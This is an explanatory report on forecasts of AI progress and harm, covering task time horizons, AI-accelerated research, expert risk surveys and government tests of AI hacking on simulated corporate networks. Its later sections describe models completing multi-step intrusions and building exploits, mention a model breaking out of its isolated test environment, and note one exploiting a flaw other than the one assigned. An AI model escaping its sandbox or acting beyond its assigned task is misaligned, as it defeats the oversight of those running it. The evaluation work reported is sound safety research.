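| Estimated human time for the task | Agent success in March 2026 | Agent success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At those low success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the four percentages suggests that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That is a doubling time of about five months, which is still fast but slower than METR's 3.6 months.

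At 80% success, the same rough calculation supports Naam. The horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success rates improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Both figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are much less certain than the growth at 50%. But if reliable performance is improving this slowly, METR is wrong to expect high-reliability horizons to follow the same trend as the 50% horizon, at least outside its own tests.

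The company data also have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, explains that an AI system estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also gave agents more ambitious work as the year went on, so the October tasks may have been harder than March tasks of the same length, which would make progress look slower than it was. On the other hand, in the six months before the September report, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

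Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they succeeded in 69% of communication tasks. A single horizon for "AI research" doesn't show these differences, and one for "the internet" would leave out even more.

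### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A projection could also underestimate progress, because the doubling time may keep falling if AI systems help to build better ones. The best outside evidence on this is METR's 11-week study of Anthropic between August and October 2026, which included access to internal records, test scores for unreleased models and about 15 staff interviews.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, they improved 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR made a less precise overall judgment, saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

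METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that the company's speedup did not come from expanding its training compute faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the acceleration could be overstated because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other resources explains much of the acceleration.

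Readers cannot settle this dispute themselves because Anthropic redacted some of the material. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Even publishing everything might therefore not produce agreement.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, with some saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and in May it had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey. But individuals can speed up a lot while the company speeds up only modestly. If AI made half of all research work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, research overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Further gains would then depend mostly on speeding up the other half.

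Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, interprets the report more alarmingly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that, by a "naive extrapolation", AI systems could be less than a year from fully taking over the work of improving themselves. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in computing power, data or new methods in the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

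Twelve months is also a small part of a five-year projection. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, they would reach about 16 work-years by December 2031.

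METR's 3.6-month estimate comes from recent models, some of which developers built with AI help, so halving it because of the Anthropic result would count part of the same acceleration twice. The result is better treated as evidence that the pace could keep changing, in which case a fixed doubling time is only a convenient assumption.

### From software to websites

None of these figures directly measures how well agents use the web. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from other organisations' benchmarks, including two tests of computer and web use, OSWorld and WebArena. Horizons on those two tests were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and other intellectual work. They were about two years behind but growing at a similar rate.

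That similarity is the best available reason to apply the software trend to the web, but it is weak evidence. METR had only overall scores for the computer-use tests, so it had to assume that success fell with task length in the same way as in software. Many agents in early 2025 also failed because they clicked in the wrong place, while missing a changed instruction later became a more common cause of failure. Better clicking could have produced a burst of progress that is a poor guide to how quickly agents will learn to notice such changes.

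If the 2025 gap still held, the 27-hour software horizon would correspond to about 16 to 40 minutes on the web. This roughly fits the results on OSWorld 2.0, where two models from spring 2026 finished less than a quarter of the workflows that take a person under 45 minutes, though newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Starting from an assumed web horizon of 30 minutes, the projections look like this:

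| Kind of task | Doubling time | 50% horizon in December 2031 | 99% horizon in December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, from 27 hours | 3.6 months | 1,400 work-years | 7 work-years |
| Software, from 27 hours | 7 months | 5 work-years | 51 hours |
| Web use, from 30 minutes | 3.6 months | 26 work-years | 6 working weeks |
| Web use, from 30 minutes | 7 months | 5 working weeks | 1 hour |

The values in the 99% column are rough because they assume that METR's curve keeps its shape. The doubling time matters more for parity online than it did for software. If it is 3.6 months, agents would be highly reliable on web tasks that take a person weeks. If it is seven months, they could be trusted with hour-long tasks but would fail about half of five-week ones. Such agents would reach website parity but might fall short of a good remote worker.

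Web use could also improve more slowly than either rate. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving software was taking about 20 months to double its horizon. Driving resembles web use because the surroundings change constantly and mistakes affect other people. If web agents improved at that rate, a 30-minute horizon would grow to only four hours by December 2031. Of the areas METR examined, only computer use had such short horizons, so METR could not tell whether areas that start behind tend to catch up or stagnate.

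## What past forecasts of AI progress and catastrophe were worth

Any projection to 2031 assumes a pace of improvement that nobody can check in advance, but some similar past forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a good reason to take a five-year forecast of capability seriously. There is much less reason to trust forecasts of catastrophe, because almost nothing has happened that could show whether they were right.

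### Three predictions that have fallen due

In February 2018, 26 researchers, including Amodei, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was "plausible in the next 5 years". The researchers expected that, without adequate defences, AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and more common and make some new ones possible. They also expected attacks to become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

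Their main example was *spear phishing*, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message to suit one particular victim. This takes skilled work, so criminals had to choose between a few convincing messages and many crude ones. The researchers thought AI would reduce this trade-off. They also expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech. They were right about impersonation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud with deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, among the harms that already occur daily. This supports their forecast of what would happen more than their forecast of when, because the five years ended in February 2023.

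The more dramatic scenarios had not come true by then. In one, criminals used AI to build ransomware that infected hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people paid €300 each to recover their data. In another, a cleaning robot carried a bomb to a finance minister. Five months after the deadline, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that most AI systems were still "passive and merely converse with users". But Brundage and colleagues had written that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might not be technically possible within five years. They also gave no probabilities, so hardly any outcome could have proved them wrong. Their report was a good guide to which attacks to prepare for but gave little help in predicting when they would happen.

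Suleyman's prediction about an AI that runs an online business under light human supervision is easier to date. In July 2023, he wrote in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* that such a system "could be as little as two years away" (Suleyman, 2023). The Decoder reported this in *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* as a prediction that AI *will* create and sell products autonomously within two years.

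As The Decoder reported it, the prediction failed. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and advertised it with an animation of the agent booking a trip, but such agents struggled to win many users, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Three months after the release, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of real freelance projects, and no developer had publicly shown a system passing Suleyman's test. This doesn't refute Suleyman's own wording, because "as little as" gives the earliest date rather than the expected one, but July 2025 looks too soon even as an earliest date. He was more accurate about the obstacles, which he thought were planning across many smaller goals and a reliable memory. Agents were still forgetting instructions on long tasks in June 2026.

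Amodei's Senate testimony, also from July 2023, concerned biological weapons. Some steps in making them require expertise that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply it, and found that models did so only "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that models would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

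He based the date on a rough calculation. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 180 to 8,000 times over three years. That range is wide, and it describes the inputs to training, so Anthropic still had to judge how much input would produce a particular skill in biology.

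The three years ended in July 2026 without any known mass attack of this kind, but Amodei had predicted what models could do without safeguards, not that an attack would happen. Developers then added safeguards, so the public cannot easily see what the models would do without them. By February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the level of biological risk they assign to their models, which suggests he was right that the risk would grow. His forecast was probably early, though, because in January 2026, two and a half years after the hearing, he still described models as approaching the point where they could guide a non-specialist through the whole process.

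The spoken remarks quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* do not include Amodei's condition about safeguards. Without it, his warning about what would happen if nobody acted sounds like an unconditional forecast.

### A scenario with numbers in it

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to score because it gives figures for particular dates. The forecasters have graded it twice, expressing the speed of real progress as a percentage of the speed in the scenario. If something that takes 9 months in the scenario took 12 in reality, the pace was 75%.

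In February 2026, the AI Futures Project first graded its scenario, AI 2027, and estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 had predicted that the best AI model would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, while its annual revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%.

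The forecasters were also broadly right about AI agents that use the web. They predicted that by mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito and would ask the user to confirm purchases. They expected these agents to be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice and slow to find users.

The forecasters' mistakes were mostly about how people would respond. In their scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and made computing power a priority, and the leading American company can keep out well-resourced criminal groups. The forecasters think neither happened. They also expected the public to care more about AI than it did, at least on the survey they chose as their measure.

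Since the forecasters graded their own predictions, their choice of method matters. They got 65% by averaging categories of prediction, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Before the second grading, they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, so the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% is not due only to faster progress.

It is too early to check the scenario's boldest prediction, that AI will completely automate coding and then reach superintelligence, all in 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would completely automate coding in mid-2027. The forecasters' record so far covers only the gradual progress they predicted, so it is weaker evidence about a sudden acceleration, which nobody has ever observed.

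### Who underestimated AI, and by how much

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Most of those who overestimated progress led AI companies, and they overestimated it only slightly.

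| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
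| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table suggests. The worst errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 the researchers' median forecast was that AI would need nearly 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, but it took less than two. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who expected it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

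Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. Company leaders also did well once he allowed for their optimism. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took 6 to 18 months.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On many benchmarks, each step of progress roughly doubles the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect the next gain to be small too.

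Forecasters had made the same kind of error before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, and it later scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given probabilities of only 9%, 7% and 20% to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks, while experts had given 21%, 25% and 44%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics like climate and nuclear war, the two groups did about equally well.

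Other forecasts were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a 2025 survey whose respondents expected AI to reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year. The actual score was 81%. Todd thinks his revenue forecast for the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

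Todd's review covers only a year and a half, and many of the misses happened because the faster trend continued, so they are closer to one big surprise than to a dozen independent ones. Someone who now raises every forecast to compensate would overshoot if the trend slowed. None of the figures in the table measures how well agents use websites, so the review only indirectly supports the claim that agents will match people online.

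### Why a good record does not carry over to rare harms

Someone who forecasts benchmark scores can learn from the results within months, as Todd did, but someone who forecasts a catastrophe may wait a lifetime. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a deadly man-made epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic was 99.7% likely according to the first and 98.5% likely according to the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.012. It would take about 190 such years to favour the first by ten to one. One epidemic would favour the second by five to one, but by then it would be too late to act on the forecast.

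Few people have shown much skill at forecasting five years ahead on any subject. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Five years is about six times as long as the superforecasters' 300 days.

A forecast of harm also has more ways to go wrong than a forecast of capability, because it depends on what attackers want, what materials they can get and how well defenders respond. Nobody can score such a forecast as a whole, but researchers can score parts of it. In one trial, beginners tried laboratory tasks with and without AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before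 they were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 5% did.

Forecasters who had underestimated AI's benchmark performance therefore overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Superforecasters, who had been the least accurate group on benchmarks, came closest this time with a median of 16%, while virology specialists predicted 40%. The groups were small, so this order is uncertain. But forecasting benchmark scores well, or knowing about viruses, does not guarantee a good forecast of how much AI will help in practice.

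### A forecast of biological risk

The most careful forecast of AI-enabled biological harm is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%.

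The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. If AI could do that, the median expert put the chance of an epidemic at 1.5%, five times the earlier estimate. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

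The experts' forecast does not imply that the risk is now 1.5%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a conditional forecast does not establish cause and effect. If AI matches virologists by early 2026, it has probably also improved quickly in many other ways, and the experts may have been reacting to all of that. Some may also have expected the test to be harder, or closer to real laboratory work, than it turned out to be.

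A later survey suggests that forecasters did not apply the fivefold increase. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry and colleagues asked 77 participants how likely a similar event was in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because this median covers superforecasters as well as experts and the event could also be an outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, so only part of the 0.3% is a forecast of deliberate attack.

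The participants also disagreed widely. A quarter gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. After they learned how little AI had helped the beginners, the median forecast fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 30 did not change their forecast.

The 2025 study is more useful for comparing precautions. The researchers asked the experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models private and hard to trick, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These estimates imply that the measures would remove roughly nine-tenths of the added risk. Someone who thinks all the percentages are too high or too low could still accept that ratio.

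Some of the experts attend workshops on AI and biosecurity or work on the subject at think tanks, and they may have chosen the field because the danger worries them. But the superforecasters, whom the institute invited for their forecasting record, gave similar answers, so the choice of experts is unlikely to explain the result by itself.

### One chance in five of catastrophe?

In July 2026 Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* gave a much more alarming number, reporting that experts saw a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. The figure comes from the study by Saeri and colleagues, mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, ranging from cyberattacks to loss of privacy. They used three rounds of the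 *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, and 21% for people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Even assuming practical, affordable precautions, they put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

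These percentages look far higher than the 0.3% for an epidemic, but the two studies asked about different things.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or damage on the scale of a civilisation, for example to democracy or privacy |
| Period | 2028 only | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
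| Figure given | Median answer | Mean answer |
| Main result | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |

The length of the period explains only a little of the gap. A chance of 0.3% a year comes to 1.5% over five years, and 1.5% a year comes to about 7%.

The definition of catastrophe probably explains more. A cyberattack that cost companies $100 billion and killed nobody would count, so the 21% is not the chance that AI will kill millions. A loss of $100 billion and a million deaths are equally bad only if each death is valued at $100,000, much less than the value governments usually use when deciding what to spend on safety. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture.

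The use of means also matters, because experts disagree widely about epidemics and a very worried minority can raise the mean a long way. If nine experts say 1% and one says 50%, the mean is 5.9% but the median is 1%.

The question's format may also have pushed the numbers up. For each risk, experts divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. People unsure how to divide a total tend towards equal shares, which here would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts did not simply split the total evenly, since their average severity for the two worst risks was about 3.5 out of 5 and an even split would give 3. But a five-level scale makes it hard to express a belief that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand.

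A literal reading of the results would be misleading. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But the actual risks are not independent, and they overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as misuse.

The panel included academics, government advisers, staff of AI safety institutes and people who manage risk for banks and other large companies. With such a broad panel, some members had to make estimates outside their field. An expert in privacy law, for example, also had to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled weapon. People who work on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and the study had no separate group of superforecasters to compare them with. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and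 reviewed its design, and two of its staff joined the panel. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. But *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, argues that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That argument works only if the true probability is roughly 10%. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that these experts consider weapons and cyberattacks among the worst dangers from AI and doubt that moderate precautions would be enough.

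### How to read a five-year forecast

The record so far suggests some rules for judging the next forecast of this kind.

1. Find the forecaster's own words, and look for "could", "as little as" and "if". When a warning depends on nobody taking precautions, a quiet few years may mean that the precautions worked.

2. Write down the date on which the forecast falls due and a result that would count against it. For a forecast made in December 2026 that agents will handle any website as well as people do, one such result would be agents that still made serious mistakes much more often than people in December 2031.

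3. Allow for optimism in company leaders' dates, but do not ignore them. If Todd's rule about six-month predictions applied in proportion to longer ones, "within five years" would mean 5 to 15 years. Nobody has tested it over that distance.

4. Before comparing two probabilities of harm, convert them to the same event and the same number of years, and check whether each is a mean or a median.

5. Trust comparisons within a survey more than the percentages themselves. If experts exaggerate every risk by a similar factor, they can still be right about which risk is worst or which precaution helps most.

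6. Decide in advance what evidence would change the forecast. Parry and colleagues asked their participants to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of a major outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The participants actually expected about 7% of beginners with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, so a result near 25% would be an early sign that they had underestimated the danger.

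## What AI systems can do in tests of hacking

Researchers can let an AI system attack a network built for the purpose and record how far it gets, whereas nobody can run an experiment to see whether AI helps someone start an epidemic. The results of these hacking tests strongly support the second premise of the case for severe harm, that the skills that make an agent useful also help an attacker. The best models can now take over a small simulated company network from start to finish if nobody is defending it. Their chances against a well-defended network are much less certain.

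### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually breaks into an organisation's network in stages. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of hacking tests for AI agents, lists five:

1. Reconnaissance: learning which computers and programs the organisation uses.
2. Scanning: checking which of them respond and which may have flaws.
3. Exploitation: using a flaw to get in.
4. Privilege escalation: turning a limited account into one with an administrator's powers.
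5. Lateral movement: going from the first computer to others, until one of them holds something valuable.

The intruder can then steal, lock or destroy data. Some attackers also phone employees or use accomplices to turn stolen money into cash, but all five stages need only a computer. AI systems that could use the internet as well as people would therefore affect cyberattacks more directly than biological attacks.

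An agent can be good at hacking without being good at using websites. GPT-5.5 fully completed only 13.0% of the office workflows in OSWorld 2.0. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, gave the same model six hacking tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them. Hacking tasks suit language models because most of the work is reading and writing code, and the model can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked. Forecasts of when agents will use the web as well as people are therefore a poor guide to when they will be able to hack well.

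### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

AISI measures progress with a time horizon like METR's, but sets the success rate at 80% instead of 50%. It uses short, self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

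Every model can use up to 2.5 million *tokens* per task. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, and a model uses tokens as it reads, reasons and issues commands. The fixed limit makes models from different years comparable, but it understates what they can do, because a real attacker could pay for more tokens. When AISI removes the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

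AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which AISI associates with the first few years of a security career. By 2025 they completed 50%. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Part of the difference may come from the periods covered. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, while AISI's earlier chart goes back to 2023.

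Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than either trend predicted. At a 4.7-month doubling time, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have become about 40 minutes by April. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time, so the true trend was somewhat higher. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks rated at eight hours or more.

AISI doesn't know whether these two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are now too easy to settle the question. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has timed few people on the six longest. The rapid growth before April is better established, because the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

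### Attacks on whole networks

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many, so AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an attacker exploits a series of flaws to reach a final target. Its main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover the initial break-in.

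AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

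The latest results come from a joint test that UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran in July and updated in August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares leading American models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Reported | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in 10 attempts |
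|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3's single success matters more than its average, because anyone can run an open-weight model without supervision. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two earlier open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. It also reports that a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. At those prices, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

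AI systems have also had partial success on other ranges. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, from October 2025, the best models completed half of the network exercises. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that leading systems could complete a substantial part of a realistic attack but could not yet reliably carry one out from start to finish. Both studies came before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and as of late October, AISI had not posted results for that model on its ranges to its blog.

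### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

An attacker who wants to use a new software flaw has to find it and then build an exploit, a working way to break in through it. AI has clearly become much better at building exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

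Anthropic's own tests show a larger jump. The company gave its models 50 known flaws in part of the Firefox browser and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 72.4% of attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in less than 1%. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out that Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections and started each attempt from a crash that someone had already found.

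Exploiting known flaws is still a dangerous skill. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that most cyberattacks use flaws that have a fix the victim hasn't installed yet. Companies often have to test a fix or shut down a system before they can install the fix. In one test, Mythos studied 18 security updates for Firefox and built working exploits for eight of the flaws they fixed. In another, it built eight exploits for flaws in the core of an operating system, and the slowest took 5.7 hours.

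AI's progress at discovering flaws is harder to judge. At 21 organisations, including companies that used Mythos Preview to check their software, the number of newly recorded serious flaws in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level. Some of that increase may reflect more searching, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

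People still have to check what the models find. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, and outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May. About 91% of those were real, but the reviewed flaws were probably not a random sample. The model also overstated how serious some flaws were. Of 27 flaws with official identification numbers, it rated eight as critical, and reviewers agreed about only one. Such mistakes may hinder defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to work through the whole list, while attackers need only one flaw that works.

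Anthropic's latest reported figure is that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, found 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) adds that the model was also less likely to break out of its isolated environment in controlled tests. A high score on known flaws is weaker evidence that a model can find unknown ones, because its training data may have described some of the known flaws. The percentage also doesn't measure false alarms.

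### An attack that experts had missed

In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a new attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages so that the recipient can check who sent them. Nobody had published the attack, so the model could not simply have remembered it. HAWK's designers meant it to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

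The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work needed to break a key, so reducing a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no working system at risk. The attack shows that a model can help find a weakness that specialists have missed, but the work was mathematical research done with a human partner. Breaking into a hospital also requires finding a way in and moving through its network.

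### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI sorts its models by the harm they could do without safeguards. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By September it had concluded that Astra had done so, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines the threshold by two conditions, either of which is enough:

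- Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The score is weak evidence for either condition because OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included information about some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different one in the same software from memory.

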